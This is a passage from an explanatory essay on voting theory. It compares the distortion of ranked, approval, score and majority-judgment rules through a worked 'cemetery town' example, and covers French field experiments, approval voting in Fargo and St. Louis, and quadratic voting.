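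In the town, A starts with 40 tokens, B with 35 and C with 25. The 60 secular voters remove tokens from A while A has any, and the 40 religious voters do the same to C. A and C both run out, so B wins whatever order the voters act in.

The guarantee has a short proof. Let W be the winner and X any other candidate. Suppose voter i removes a token that voter j had placed on j's favorite, F. W still has a token at that point, so i likes W at least as much as F. Writing d for distance:

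d(i, W) ≤ d(i, F) ≤ d(i, X) + d(X, j) + d(j, F) ≤ d(i, X) + 2d(j, X)

The second step is the triangle inequality. The third holds because F is j's favorite and so is no further from j than X is. Adding this up over all the voters, each of whom removes one token and placed one, W's total cost is at most three times X's. (The last voter counts as removing W's last token.)

Plurality does much worse in this version. *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting* (2026) reports that plurality's distortion is 2m − 1, or 19 with ten candidates, while that of Copeland's method never exceeds 5. The ballot is the cause, because a theorem by David Kempe, reported in the same paper, implies that no rule without lotteries can guarantee less than 2m − 1 if each voter names only one candidate.

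Head-to-head totals contain most of the useful information in the rankings. Lin and Wang (2026) proved in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* that the best deterministic rule using only these totals has a distortion between 3.18 and 3.83. According to Ghasemi and colleagues, the lowest possible distortion with full rankings and a lottery is between 2.11 and 2.14.

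Distances give better guarantees than utilities that add up to one because they limit how much more one voter can have at stake than another. A voter's distances to A and B can't differ by more than the distance between A and B, and a voter who is nearly indifferent between two candidates who are far apart must be far from both. Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues (2023), in *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation*, consider the distance assumption hard to justify in most settings. The assumption suits a choice of where to build a library better than the town's cemetery election, where the secular voters are nearly indifferent because the office doesn't concern them.

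### Rankings with mistakes in them

Both versions assume that voters rank the candidates perfectly, however small the differences between them. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, assume instead that voters sometimes put two candidates in the wrong order, and do so more often when the difference in utility is small. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a voter ranks x above y with probability

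1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

The parameter β measures how closely rankings follow utilities. When β is 5, a voter whose utilities for two candidates differ by 0.1 ranks them correctly 62 percent of the time, and one whose utilities differ by 0.9 does so 99 percent of the time. When β is 20, these figures rise to 88 percent and almost 100 percent.

In a very large electorate of such voters, Alipour and Goyal proved that the Borda count and Copeland's method both have a distortion of at most

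β(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

however many candidates there are. This is about 2.2 when β is 1, 5.1 when β is 5, and 20 when β is 20.

Mistakes help because they reveal strength of preference. In the example where everyone ranks B second, voters who cared only about their first choice would order the other three candidates at random, so B would no longer be second on every ballot and wouldn't win.

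The town's two sets of utilities would also produce different ballots. With all the utilities divided by 10 so that they run from 0 to 1, and with β set to 5, A can expect about 30 votes to B's 70 under set I. Under set II with the same β, the religious voters almost always rank A above B, but the secular voters often get the order wrong because they hardly care. A can then expect to win by about 58 to 42. If the voters are more careful, with β at 20, B wins under set II by about 56 to 44. The guarantee gets worse as β rises because more accurate rankings carry less information here about how strongly voters care.

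Plurality's distortion is still limited in this model, but the limit depends on the number of candidates or grows exponentially with β. Alipour and Goyal proved that with m candidates, the distortion is at least roughly m/2 − 1 or e^β/2 − 1, whichever is smaller. In their example, many equally good candidates split the vote. Plurality Veto, the best rule in the distance version, also gets worse as candidates are added.

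| | Utilities that add up to one | Distances | Rankings with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | At most m² | 2m − 1 | At least about m/2 − 1 or e^β/2 − 1, whichever is smaller |
| Copeland | No limit | 5 | At most about β, for large β |
| Borda | No limit | Grows with m | At most about β, for large β |

Alipour and Goyal conclude that the measure matches most theorists' low opinion of plurality once voters can make mistakes. This is convincing when there are many candidates. But with ten candidates and a β of 5, they prove only that plurality can lose a factor of about 4 and that the Borda count can't lose a factor of more than 5.1, so they haven't shown that plurality is worse.

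The model also assumes that β is the same for everyone, which lets it compare one person's utilities with another's. But a voter who cares little and knows the candidates well will rank them consistently, so the model can't distinguish that voter from one who cares a lot. The town's secular voters might rank the religious candidate, A, last every time out of habit or loyalty, without minding much if A won.

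### Marking strong preferences

Voters could also show strength of preference on purpose. Kahng, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *Voting with Preference Intensities*, studied a ballot on which voters rank the candidates and can mark any step from one candidate to the next as a strong preference. A step is strong if the lower candidate is worth at most a fraction α of the higher one to the voter.

If α is one half, the religious voters in set I would write A > B ≫ C, where ≫ marks a strong preference, and the secular voters would use ≫ for the step down to A. In set II, the religious voters would write A ≫ B ≫ C and the secular voters would not use ≫ at all, so the two towns' ballots would no longer be identical.

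How much the marks help depends on what an unmarked step means. If voters must mark every strong preference, an unmarked step means that the next candidate is worth more than half as much. If marking is voluntary, it means nothing. The table gives the most the town could lose by electing A or B when each voter's utilities add up to 1 and everyone marks the ballot as described above:

| What the ballots show | A wins | B wins |
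|---|---|---|
| Rankings only, either set | 4.56 | 4.43 |
| Set I, voluntary marks | 3.97 | 3.36 |
| Set I, compulsory marks | 3.24 | 1.08 |
| Set II, voluntary marks | 2.58 | 4.43 |
| Set II, compulsory marks | 1.26 | 3.23 |

With marks of either kind, the safer choice is now the right one in both towns, but compulsory marks give a much stronger guarantee.

Voluntary marks can't improve a rule's distortion, though, because distortion measures the worst possible election, and voters in that election might not mark anything. Kahng and colleagues left open how much compulsory marks help rules without lotteries. They proved that the distortion of these rules must still grow at least as fast as m to the power of 1.25, compared with m² for plain rankings, but they didn't find a rule that does better than m². For rules with lotteries, compulsory marks improve distortion by at most a constant factor,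 whatever the value of α.

The results are similar in the distance version, where a step is strong if the nearer candidate is at most α times as far away as the next. Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*, point out that the best guarantee remains 3 when marks are voluntary. When marks are compulsory, they found a rule that guarantees well below 3 if the voters' first strong preferences come near the top of their ballots, as they expect in most real elections. They also proved that no rule without lotteries can guarantee less than

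1 + 2 × the larger of α and (1 − α^k) / (1 + α^k)

where k is half the number of candidates, rounded down. With two candidates and the best choice of α, this is 1.83. With ten it is 2.41, and it approaches 3 as more candidates run.

Abbaszadeh and colleagues proved that, even when marking is voluntary, a rule that uses only the rankings can have a guarantee 2.8 times as bad as a rule that also uses the marks, given ten candidates and an α of one half. So the case for offering such marks is stronger than the unchanged worst case suggests, at least if voters use them honestly. All these results assume that they do, but a secular voter in set II who wanted B to win would have an obvious reason to mark the step down to A.

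### Worst cases and ordinary elections

A high distortion means that a terrible result is possible, but it may not reflect how a rule performs in most elections. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, in *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, call the worst-case model the least practical of the three they study. When they assumed instead that each voter's utilities are drawn at random from a uniform distribution, in which every value in a range is equally likely, the Borda count had the highest expected total utility of any ranked rule, even though its distortion is infinite. In a random model and in a set of real data, they found that the Borda count and several other scoring rules lost very little welfare on average.

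Gonczarowski and colleagues also think that judging rules by the worst case is too conservative. They still take the worst case over rankings, but they average over the utilities that could have produced those rankings, assuming that all utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution. With two candidates, majority rule is then best for any distribution. For more candidates they propose binomial voting, a scoring rule that can be used without knowing the distribution. With four candidates it gives 15, 11, 5 and 1 points, so the largest gap is between second and third place. With three it gives 7, 4 and 1 points, which are evenly spaced, so the winner is always the same as under the Borda count. In the town, that winner is B.

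The assumption of a single distribution doesn't fit the cemetery town, where everybody knows in advance that the religious families have more at stake.

The average welfare loss can also be large. *Beyond the worst case* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2023) considers electorates in which each voter's utility for each candidate is almost always 0 and very rarely 1. The chance of a 1 is so low that on average only one voter cares about one candidate, and everyone ranks the candidates they don't care about at random. No ranked rule can distinguish the one real preference from the random rankings, so the average loss grows in proportion to the number of candidates, and choosing a winner at random is nearly as good as any ranked rule. If utilities are instead spread evenly over a range, even a random choice loses at most a factor of 2.

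Caragiannis and Fehrs studied electorates where every utility is either 0 or 1. They found that if voters also report their utility for just one candidate, selected by the voting rule, the average welfare loss stays below a fixed factor however many candidates run.

The possible welfare loss also depends on voters' motives. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (2023) assumes that people give some weight to everyone else's welfare when they rank the candidates. The loss under Copeland's method then has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of candidates. If the secular voters in the cemetery town thought about what the office meant to the religious families, some of them might rank A first.

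### What the ratio assumes

Boutilier and colleagues assume that people have utilities that express strength of preference, that it makes sense to compare these between people, and that the goal is to maximize their sum. They accept that each assumption fails in some settings where people vote. Making each voter's utilities add up to 1 is one way to compare utilities between people, and other ways give different results. With two candidates, the best lottery loses a factor of 1.5 if each voter's utilities add up to 1, but only 1.33 if they run from 0 to 1, according to *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*.

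Distortion also depends on where zero utility is, which a utilitarian usually doesn't need to know. Comparing the gaps between candidates' utilities across voters is enough to find the candidate with the highest total, but not to say that one total is 1.43 times another. If the secular voters' utilities in set II were 2, 1 and 0 instead of 10, 9 and 8, every gap would be the same, but the totals for A and B would be 400 and 135, a ratio of nearly 3.

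The distance version has the same difficulty. The gaps in set II can be fitted to distances only if the secular voters are at least 3.5 units from every candidate. If they are as close as the triangle inequality allows, B's total distance from the voters is 607.5 and A's is 342.5, a ratio of 1.77. In all three cases, the town loses 265 points by electing B instead of A.

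## Ballots on which voters give grades or scores

A town that doesn't want to guess at strength of preference can ask voters to judge each candidate separately. Three well-known methods do this:

- Approval voting: the ballot records a yes or a no for each candidate. The clerk counts the yeses, and the candidate with the most wins.
- Score voting, also called range or evaluative voting: the ballot records a number for each candidate on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10. The clerk adds up each candidate's numbers, and the highest total wins.
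- Majority judgment, which Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki devised: the ballot records a grade for each candidate, in words that run from, say, "excellent" to "reject". The clerk lines up each candidate's grades from lowest to highest and takes the middle one, or the lower of the two middle ones. The candidate with the highest median grade wins. If some candidates tie, the clerk removes one copy of the shared median grade from each and finds the medians again, until they differ.

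Plurality voters in a sense give scores too, since they give one candidate a 1 and the others a 0. Hillinger (2005), in *The Case for Utilitarian Voting*, argues that score methods only remove the restrictions on how voters use the scale, and he can think of no argument against doing so. Score ballots can also show that voters find no candidate acceptable, which rankings can't. *A Note on Data Simulations for Voting by Evaluation* (2021) suggests that a town could cancel an election if no candidate reached a minimum level of approval.

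Suppose that the town's voters report their utilities honestly and approve every candidate worth 5 or more to them. The three methods then give these results:

| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set I, approvals | 40 | 100 | 60 | B |
| Set I, total score | 400 | 895 | 565 | B |
| Set I, median grade | 0 | 9 | 9 | B |
| Set II, approvals | 100 | 60 | 60 | A |
| Set II, total score | 880 | 615 | 565 | A |
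| Set II, median grade | 8 | 9 | 9 | B |

Approval and score voting elect the candidate with the highest total utility in both towns, which no ranked rule can do without a lottery. Majority judgment elects B in both. B and C tie with a median of 9, but after the tie-break removes 20 nines from each, C's median falls to 0, while B's falls only to 8 in set I or 1 in set II. In set II, more than half of the voters give B a 9 or a 10, so B's original median is 9 whether the 40 religious voters give B a 1 or an 8. Majority judgment can even reject a candidate who has both a majority and the higher total. If three voters give x grades of 10, 5 and 3, and give y grades of 8, 7 and 0, in the same order, then two of them prefer x and x's total is higher, but y wins because its median is 7 and x's is 5.

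If voters give the best candidate the top score and the worst candidate the bottom score, a candidate with no chance of winning can still change who wins. This was one of Arrow's reasons for rejecting sums of scores. Hillinger answers that voters could judge each candidate against a fixed standard, so that removing one candidate would not change the others' scores. That is correct, but a voter who wants to influence the contest between the leading candidates still has good reason to use the full scale.

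### Withholding approval

A's victory by 100 approvals to 60 in the cemetery town depends on 60 secular voters approving all three candidates. A ballot that approves everyone has the same effect on the result as staying at home, and real voters rarely cast one. In St. Louis's March 2025 mayoral primary, which used approval voting, only 0.4 percent of voters approved all four candidates, according to approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025), a report based on the ballot records.

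If the secular voters withhold approval from A to help their own candidates, A falls to 40 approvals, and B and C tie at 60. (A still wins if no more than 39 of the 60 do this.) Their ballots then look the same as those of the secular voters in set I, to whom A is a disaster, so the clerk can no longer tell mild opponents from bitter ones. If the voters in each secular bloc also withhold approval from the other secular candidate, A wins 40 to 35 to 25, the same result as under plurality.

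Approval voting leaves each voter to decide where to draw the line, so a voter with utilities of 10, 9 and 8 can approve one, two or three candidates without misstating any preference. The best place to draw it depends on how other people vote. For a voter in bloc 2, approving C helps if the close contest is between C and A, but hurts if it is between C and B.

### Why no ballot is always best

Ranked methods have the same difficulty. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that any ranked rule that always picks one of three or more possible winners without a lottery either sometimes rewards a false ranking or lets one voter dictate the result.

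Gibbard also proved a theorem that covers every kind of ballot, including approvals, scores and grades. If at least three results are possible and no single voter can always dictate the result, then some voter, with some preferences, has no ballot that is best whatever everyone else does. This follows from the result for rankings. If every voter always had a best ballot, they could give their rankings to a clerk, who would fill in the best ballot for each of them. Nobody would gain by giving the clerk a false ranking, so one voter would have to be a dictator. Kim (2013) reviews this work and what followed in *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, and concludes that asking voters how strong their preferences are doesn't help to design a rule under which honesty is always best.

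The theorems assume that voters may have any preferences. If everyone fits on Duncan Black's left-right line, a rule that elects the median voter's favorite gives nobody a reason to lie. A voter to the left of the median changes nothing by naming someone further left, and naming someone to the median's right can only move the result further from that voter's own position.

Majority judgment applies the same idea to grades. A voter who wants B's final grade to be as close as possible to the grade they think B deserves does best to grade B honestly. *Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates* (2023) studies a whole class of grading rules with this property. It also reports that Paris adopted a version of majority judgment for its 2020 participatory budget, letting residents grade as many projects as they liked on a four-step scale. The assumption about what voters want may fit a city budget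 better than a presidential race, where most voters care who wins and not what grade the winner gets. In the example with x and y, the voter who gave x a 10 and y an 8 could make x win by giving y a 0 instead, which would lower y's median from 7 to 0.

### Exaggeration with only two candidates

In a majority-rule election between two candidates, a voter who lies about their preference can only help the candidate they like less. The economists Eric Maskin and Partha Dasgupta criticize score voting for lacking this protection against dishonest voting.

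In set II, if only A and B stand, honest scores elect A by 880 to 615, a lead of 265 points. Each secular voter who gives A a 0 instead of an 8 cuts that lead by 8, so 34 such voters are enough to elect B. The religious voters can respond by lowering B from 1 to 0, but this adds only 40 points to A's lead, and 39 secular voters can still overturn it. The religious voters have little room to exaggerate because their honest scores are already near the ends of the scale. If everyone exaggerates fully, B wins by 600 to 400, which is the majority result with every vote multiplied by ten.

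No other way of adding up scores would fix this. Kim reports a proof by Azrieli and Kim that with two options, no rule that gives voters a reason to be honest can outperform the best rules based only on which option each voter prefers. Every supporter of B, however lukewarm, wants their ballot to count for B as much as possible, so lukewarm and passionate supporters hand in the same ballot. Voters reveal how much they care only if expressing a strong preference means giving something up, such as part of a budget of votes or, when there are three candidates, influence over a different pair.

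### A rule that rewards honesty about the middle candidate

Kim uses that second kind of cost. Suppose a voter's favorite of three candidates is worth 1 to them, the last choice 0 and the middle one v, and that the ballot gives these candidates 1, 0 and s points. A higher s helps the middle candidate beat the voter's last choice but also makes it more likely to beat the favorite. If every pair of candidates is equally likely to be in a close contest, then in a large electorate the benefit the voter can expect from the ballot rises and falls with

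s × v + (1 − s) × (1 − v)

Giving the middle candidate a higher score, s, helps a voter whose real opinion of that candidate, v, is above one half and hurts a voter whose v is below one half. So if the ballot offers only a low and a high value of s, voters do best to choose the one that matches their real opinion. If they could choose any value from 0 to 1, they would all choose either 0 or 1. Kim proved that when there are at least three options, some rule that makes honesty worthwhile in this way gives a higher expected total utility than any ranked rule.

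Kim's result is compatible with Gibbard's theorem because it requires only that honesty be a voter's best strategy when the others are honest too. It also assumes that nobody can tell the candidates apart in advance and that all voters' utilities come from the same distribution. The town violates both assumptions. If its ballots let voters give their middle candidate either a quarter of a point or three-quarters, honest religious voters would give B three-quarters in set I and a quarter in set II. B would still win both times, in set II with at least 51 points to A's 40. The ballots would record where each voter's middle candidate stands between the other two, but the town needs to know how much more the religious families have at stake than anyone else.

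### Lehtinen's defense of strategic voting

The philosopher Aki Lehtinen thinks strategic voting often supplies information that the ballot leaves out. In *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* (2015), he reports that in his earlier models the candidate with the highest total utility won more often under strategic voting than under sincere voting, for every commonly used rule he had studied. Strategic votes tend to go to candidates with broad support rather than to those with passionate supporters and many enemies.

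The town's plurality election shows how this can work. C's 25 supporters can vote for C or switch to B. Switching helps them if A and B are nearly tied, but hurts them if A and C are. In set I they would gain 9 points if B beat A and 10 if C did, so they should switch if a close race between A and B is more than 10/9 times as likely as one between A and C (ignoring ties between B and C). In set II they would gain only 1 point if B beat A and 2 if C did, so they should switch only if a close race between A and B is more than twice as likely. If this ratio is between 10/9 and 2, C's supporters switch in set I and B wins, but they stay with C in set II and A wins. In each case the winner is the candidate with the highest total utility, even though voters can name only one candidate on the ballot.

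The result depends on voters being unsure of the candidates' chances. If everyone in the cemetery town knew that C had no chance, C's supporters would switch to B to gain a single point each, and total utility would fall from 880 to 615. This example doesn't refute Lehtinen's claim, which is about what typically happens in his models, but it shows that strategic voting helps only when voters' beliefs allow strength of preference to affect how they vote.

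Lehtinen goes much further and argues that theorists should stop judging voting rules by conditions such as IIA. An election's result depends on how voters behave, which depends on their utilities and on what they expect others to do. Even if a rule satisfies IIA when everyone votes sincerely, voters may react to a third candidate by changing their ballots. According to Lehtinen, strategic voting can lead to violations of every condition that some common rules satisfy and others don't. He would instead define the best candidate as the one with the highest total utility and compare how often each rule elects that candidate. This requires comparing utilities between people, which he thinks is acceptable here because the same comparison applies to every rule under study.

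This is a good reason to test rules with realistic voters. The conditions can still be useful, since strategic voters may cause violations more often under some rules than others. Lehtinen says only that a rule that satisfies a condition on paper isn't guaranteed to violate it less often in practice. His argument also doesn't favor score voting in particular. Score voting would always elect the candidate with the highest total utility if ballots matched utilities, but he calls it so open to manipulation that very few theorists would expect this to happen.

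### When a majority's favorite loses

Even honest score voting can produce a result that many people find unacceptable. Suppose that 51 voters give A a 10 and B a 9, while 49 give B a 10 and A a 0. More than half of the voters rank A first, but B wins by 949 to 510. Approval voting does the same if the 51 approve both candidates and the 49 approve only B. (Majority judgment elects A, whose median is 10 to B's 9.)

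Defenders of these methods think B should win, because the 51 give up one point each and the 49 gain ten each. *A Note on Data Simulations for Voting by Evaluation* argues that such rules shouldn't agree too closely with one-round majority voting, since they have information that majority voting ignores. Campaigners make a similar case. California Approves' press release *Approval Voting Primary Measure Filed with California Attorney General* (2026) promises that a candidate with 51 percent support and 49 percent opposition could lose to a rival whom 55 or 60 percent approve. It also says candidates would win "broadly, not just intensely". That slogan conflicts with the idea that approval ballots measure strength of preference, and it would count against A in the cemetery town, where A has narrow, intense support and mild opposition.

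Critics can reply that the 51 lose only because they scored honestly. Had they given B a 0, A would have won by 510 to 490, so a majority can lose by admitting that it likes the other side's candidate. Some critics also dislike the kind of politician who benefits. Ben Koppelman, the North Dakota legislator who sponsored a ban on approval voting, said that approval voting favors "vanilla" candidates who don't take hard stances, according to Marshall Independent's *ND governor signs bill doing away with Fargo's unusual voting system* (2025).

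With two candidates, scoring elects the same winner as majority rule if both sides exaggerate equally, so a defender might argue that even at worst the town is no worse off than under majority rule. But one side may exaggerate more than the other. Suppose 51 voters honestly give A a 10 and B a 3, and 49 honestly give B a 10 and A an 8. A wins under majority rule and also on honest scores, 902 to 643. If only the 49 exaggerate, by giving A a 0, A's total drops to 510 and B wins. The case for scores therefore depends on how people actually fill in their ballots.

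### Experiments beside French presidential elections

France has the longest series of large trials. During the 2002 presidential election, Balinski, Laraki and two colleagues tested approval voting with 5,000 voters, and researchers ran a similar experiment in 2007 that added score voting. *Framed Field Experiments* (Baujard, 2010) describes the approach, which copies the place, date and procedure of the official election as closely as possible. Participants therefore judge real candidates just after hearing them campaign.

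In 2012, researchers invited about 5,000 voters in three towns to try approval voting and three kinds of score voting during the first round, and 2,340 took part. *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2013) compares the results with those of the official system, in which each voter names one candidate and the top two go to a runoff. It finds that the official system favors what it calls exclusive candidates, who arouse strong feelings, while scores favor inclusive candidates, who appeal to more of the electorate. In *Vote par approbation, vote par note*, Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues report that approval voting also ranked the candidates in a different order from the official vote, even after the researchers corrected for who had chosen to take part.

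A candidate who is many people's second or third choice gains from any ballot that lets voters support more than one candidate. Approval ballots can also change how people interpret an election. The official results of France's 2017 presidential election suggested that voters had rejected the existing parties. In *Retelling the Story of the 2017 French Presidential Election*, Baujard and Lebon (2020) found from approval ballots that the barriers between political camps, and between traditional and populist parties, had weakened in voters' minds.

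The 2022 trials came out differently. In one, described in *Voter Autrement 2022* (2026), 1,972 people recruited to represent the French population tried approval voting, score voting and majority judgment. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2025), in *2022 French Presidential Election*, report that all three methods would have produced the same winner as the official one, and that a second, unrepresentative survey at polling stations gave the same result. With two of the three methods, the order of the other candidates also hardly changed, unlike in most experiments since 2002. Baujard and her colleagues attribute this to a change in how voters saw the candidates. If they are right, the size of the advantage for inclusive candidates depends on whether the leading candidates in the official vote are also widely acceptable.

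They also warn that results under majority judgment can jump sharply. In the town, for example, A has 40 tens and 60 zeros in set I. If secular voters changed their 0 for A to a 10 one at a time, A's median would stay at 0 through the first ten changes and jump to 10 with the eleventh.

The experiments also suggest that the meaning of a score depends on the scale, so whoever chooses the scale may influence the result even if every voter is sincere. Arithmetically, a scale from −1 to 1 is the same as a scale from 0 to 2, since adding 1 to every score leaves the order of the totals unchanged. But the 2012 participants did not treat their different scales as equivalent. Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017), in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, found that negative grades have a symbolic power that affects some candidates more than others. One plausible reason is that a 0 looks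 neutral on the first scale and like a condemnation on the second. Concern about this effect led researchers to design the 2017 experiment to separate the influence of negative grades from that of the scale's length, and Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020) called some of the effects "regrettable" in their paper's title.

Most voters seem to be sincere. Baujard and Lebon (2022), in *Not-so-strategic voters*, estimated from the 2017 experiment that insincere strategic votes made up less than 7 percent of the votes cast. When voters had to choose between expressing their opinion and influencing the result, they were twice as likely to express their opinion. These findings are reassuring about lying but less informative about approval voting, where a secular voter in the cemetery town could defeat A with a sincere ballot.

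It is also hard to know how far to trust these results as forecasts. The experimental ballots did not affect who won, so participants had no practical reason to exaggerate, and the candidates had campaigned for votes under the official rules. The participants may also be unusual. A separate online trial in 2022 attracted 2,308 people. Samples of this kind leaned so heavily to the left that *Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots* (2024) had to reweight them by how people said they had actually voted.

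### Public elections by approval voting

Two American cities have used approval voting in binding elections. In Fargo, North Dakota, voters adopted it through a citizens' initiative after a task force recommended it and the city commission took no action, according to Oxendahl's (2025) testimony to the state legislature. The city used it in three elections, the last in 2024. In 2022, Mayor Timothy Mahoney won re-election with approval from 64.6 percent of voters, who approved 1.6 candidates on average (approval.vote, *Fargo, ND Mayor*, 2022). In 2024, the two winners of commission seats had approval from only 46.3 and 44.5 percent (approval.vote, *Fargo, ND City Commissioner*, 2024). Approval voting reduces vote splitting, but it can't guarantee that a majority approves of the winner.

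North Dakota's governor vetoed a ban on approval voting in 2023, but his successor signed one on April 16, 2025. Supporters of the ban wanted uniform elections across the state, while Mahoney said that the people of Fargo had liked approval voting. In June 2026, five candidates ran to succeed Mahoney in the first mayoral election after the ban. Josh Boschee won with 46.7 percent of the vote to Michelle Turnberg's 27.7, according to the unofficial count in Ground News' *State Sen. Josh Boschee Projected Winner in Fargo Mayoral Election* (2026). Most voters chose someone else, but Turnberg would have needed about 87 percent of the other three candidates' voters to beat Boschee head to head. Because voters could no longer mark every candidate they approved of, the results don't show how many approved of Boschee.

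St. Louis uses approval voting only in the primary, and the two candidates with the most approvals go on to a general election. In the March 2025 primary, 68 percent of voters approved of Cara Spencer and 33 percent approved of the mayor, Tishaura Jones. Spencer then won the April general election with 64.1 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Mayoral election in St. Louis, Missouri (2025)*.

About two-thirds of the primary voters approved only one candidate, but most supporters of Michael Butler, who came third, approved more than one. Only 15.6 percent of them approved nobody else, and 60.6 percent also approved Spencer. Most people who backed one of the two leading candidates had little to gain from a second mark, while most of Butler's supporters used theirs to keep a say in who would reach the runoff. A critic could take the two-thirds figure as a sign that approval voting turns into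 plurality in practice, but a one-name ballot would have made these voters choose between Butler and a leading candidate.

Other cities in Missouri can no longer copy the St. Louis primary. A constitutional amendment of November 2024 limits voters to as many votes for an office as there are seats to fill. Ballotpedia's *Article VIII, Missouri Constitution* shows that the amendment exempts nonpartisan city elections where an ordinance already allowed more votes, so the St. Louis primary remains legal. In March 2026 the city approved *Ordinance 72106*, which submits to voters a proposal to extend its nonpartisan top-two system to special elections for the board of aldermen.

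The largest proposal is in California, where 61 candidates ran in the June 2026 primary for governor and the two who advanced received 28 and 24.6 percent of the vote. In September, California Approves submitted an initiative that would let voters approve any number of candidates in primaries for state and congressional office. The top two would still advance to the general election. The public could comment on the text until October 12, and the campaign must still collect enough signatures to put the measure on the ballot.

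## Making strong preferences costly to express

When voters give up nothing by scoring an option very high or very low, those who want to win have a reason to exaggerate. A voter's claim to care a great deal is more believable if making it requires giving something up, such as money, time or influence over another decision, because people who care less won't want to give up as much.

Suppose another town of 100 voters has to choose between keeping a playground and turning it into a parking lot. Fifty-five voters want the parking lot, and each would gain 1 point of utility if it won. The other 45, mostly parents of young children, would each gain 3 points if the playground stayed. Majority rule picks the parking lot, although its total gain is 55 points and the playground's is 135.

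### Votes at a quadratic price

The town could sell votes. Assume for now that a point of utility is worth $100 to everyone, and that every voter thinks each vote they buy raises their side's chance of winning by 2 percentage points. A vote is then worth $2 to an X supporter and $6 to a Y supporter. At a fixed price of $4, the X supporters would buy nothing and the Y supporters would buy as many votes as they could afford. At $1, everyone would buy as many as they could afford. The purchases at either price wouldn't show that each Y supporter has three times as much at stake as each X supporter.

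Quadratic voting charges v² dollars for v votes. The first vote costs $1, the second another $3, the third another $5 and the fourth another $7. An X supporter values each vote at $2, so she buys only one, while a Y supporter buys three. Y wins by 135 votes to 55, the same numbers as the total gains.

More generally, let g be a voter's gain in dollars and p the amount by which each vote raises their side's chance of winning. The voter's expected benefit from v votes, minus the price, is

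p × g × v − v²

This is largest when v = pg/2. If p is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to their gains, and the side with the larger total gain wins. Only a quadratic price has this property. If v votes cost v³ dollars, people would buy votes in proportion to the square root of their gains, and a Y supporter would buy only about 1.7 times as many votes as an X supporter. Steeper prices would bring the result closer to majority rule, because everyone would buy nearly the same number of votes.

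Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, proved that the method works in large electorates even though p is not exactly the same for everyone. In their model there are two options, and each voter's gain or loss is an independent random draw from one distribution with a limit at each end. Voters know the distribution and their own stake but nobody else's. An extra dollar is worth the same to everyone, voters act separately, and the outcome shifts gradually rather than abruptly between the options when the vote is nearly tied. In equilibrium, when no voter would do better by buying a different number of votes, the expected welfare loss shrinks to zero as a share of what is at stake as the number of voters grows.

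The difficult part of the proof concerns voters on the losing side who have a lot at stake. If Y were sure to win by only five votes, any X supporter could buy six more votes for less than $50 and gain $100. If Y were sure to win by an enormous margin, no single vote would matter, so Y's supporters would stop buying votes. The lead therefore settles near the size at which only someone with almost the largest possible stake would find it worthwhile to overturn it alone. Such a voter occasionally appears and reverses the result, but the chance of this is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters.

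The economists Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang tested a similar method in the laboratory, paying each participant the average of what the others had spent on votes. Casella and Macé (2020) report in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* that total welfare was significantly higher than under majority rule. People with moderate stakes gained most because of the payments. They bought more votes than the theory predicts, while people with extreme stakes bought fewer. Once participants had enough experience, 90 percent of the groups chose this method over majority rule.

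### Wealth, collusion and beliefs

The assumption that a dollar is worth the same to everyone is false in any real town. Suppose the parents are poorer, and an extra dollar matters three times as much to each of them as to an X supporter. Keeping the playground is then worth only $100 to each parent, so each buys one vote and X wins by 55 to 45. X wins whenever a dollar matters more than about 2.45 times as much to the parents, because the 135 votes they would otherwise buy are about 2.45 times X's 55. Jon Eguia and Dimitrios Xefteris proved more generally, as Casella and Macé summarize, that quadratic voting picks the option people are willing to pay the most for in total. That option also has the highest total utility only if differences in wealth don't distort what people will pay.

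Returning the money doesn't solve this. In the original example the town collects $460. If each voter gets back the average of what the others spent, the X supporters come out less than $4 ahead, which is little compensation for losing an outcome worth $100 to them. In *Voting Squared* (2015), Eric Posner and Glen Weyl nevertheless recommend quadratic voting as a remedy for the tyranny of the majority and argue it should improve equity. It would help a minority that cares intensely, but much less if that minority is poor. Casella and Macé think building a link between wealth and political power into an institution "evokes justified repugnance".

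Groups can also save money by spreading their purchases over more people. If 20 X supporters each agreed to buy six votes for $36 instead of one vote for $1, X would win by 155 to 135 and each of them would gain $100. Such a deal is hard to enforce because each member would prefer to buy one vote and let the others pay. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) reports that Weyl found the method somewhat robust against certain forms of collusion and fraud.

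One person posing as several doesn't face this enforcement problem. A Y supporter who pays $9 for three votes could get nine votes for the same money by posing as nine people who each buy one. In general, splitting a budget evenly among n accounts multiplies the votes by the square root of n. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) points out that this undermines quadratic voting on blockchains, where people vote with digital tokens and can open as many accounts as they like. A town with a reliable electoral roll is much less vulnerable to this.

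The method also depends on voters having similar beliefs about their chances of affecting the result. If the X supporters thought each vote was three times as likely to matter as the parents did, they would buy three votes each and win by 165 to 135. In large electorates, these beliefs may hardly affect what people do. In Lalley and Weyl's model, when one option has the larger average gain, the number of votes an ordinary voter buys shrinks in proportion as the electorate grows. With a million voters, it might be a few hundred-thousandths of a vote, costing a tiny fraction of a cent. According to Casella and Macé, the economists Louis Kaplow and Scott Kominers objected that other motives could easily outweigh calculations on this scale. Someone who spent a dollar just to express an opinion would have as much influence as thousands of people who bought votes based on their chances of affecting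 the result.

### Equal budgets of credits

To keep money out of politics, a town could give everyone the same number of credits to use for votes on several issues at once. The credits needed would still rise with the square of the number of votes cast on an issue, so people who voted more heavily on one issue would have less influence on the others.

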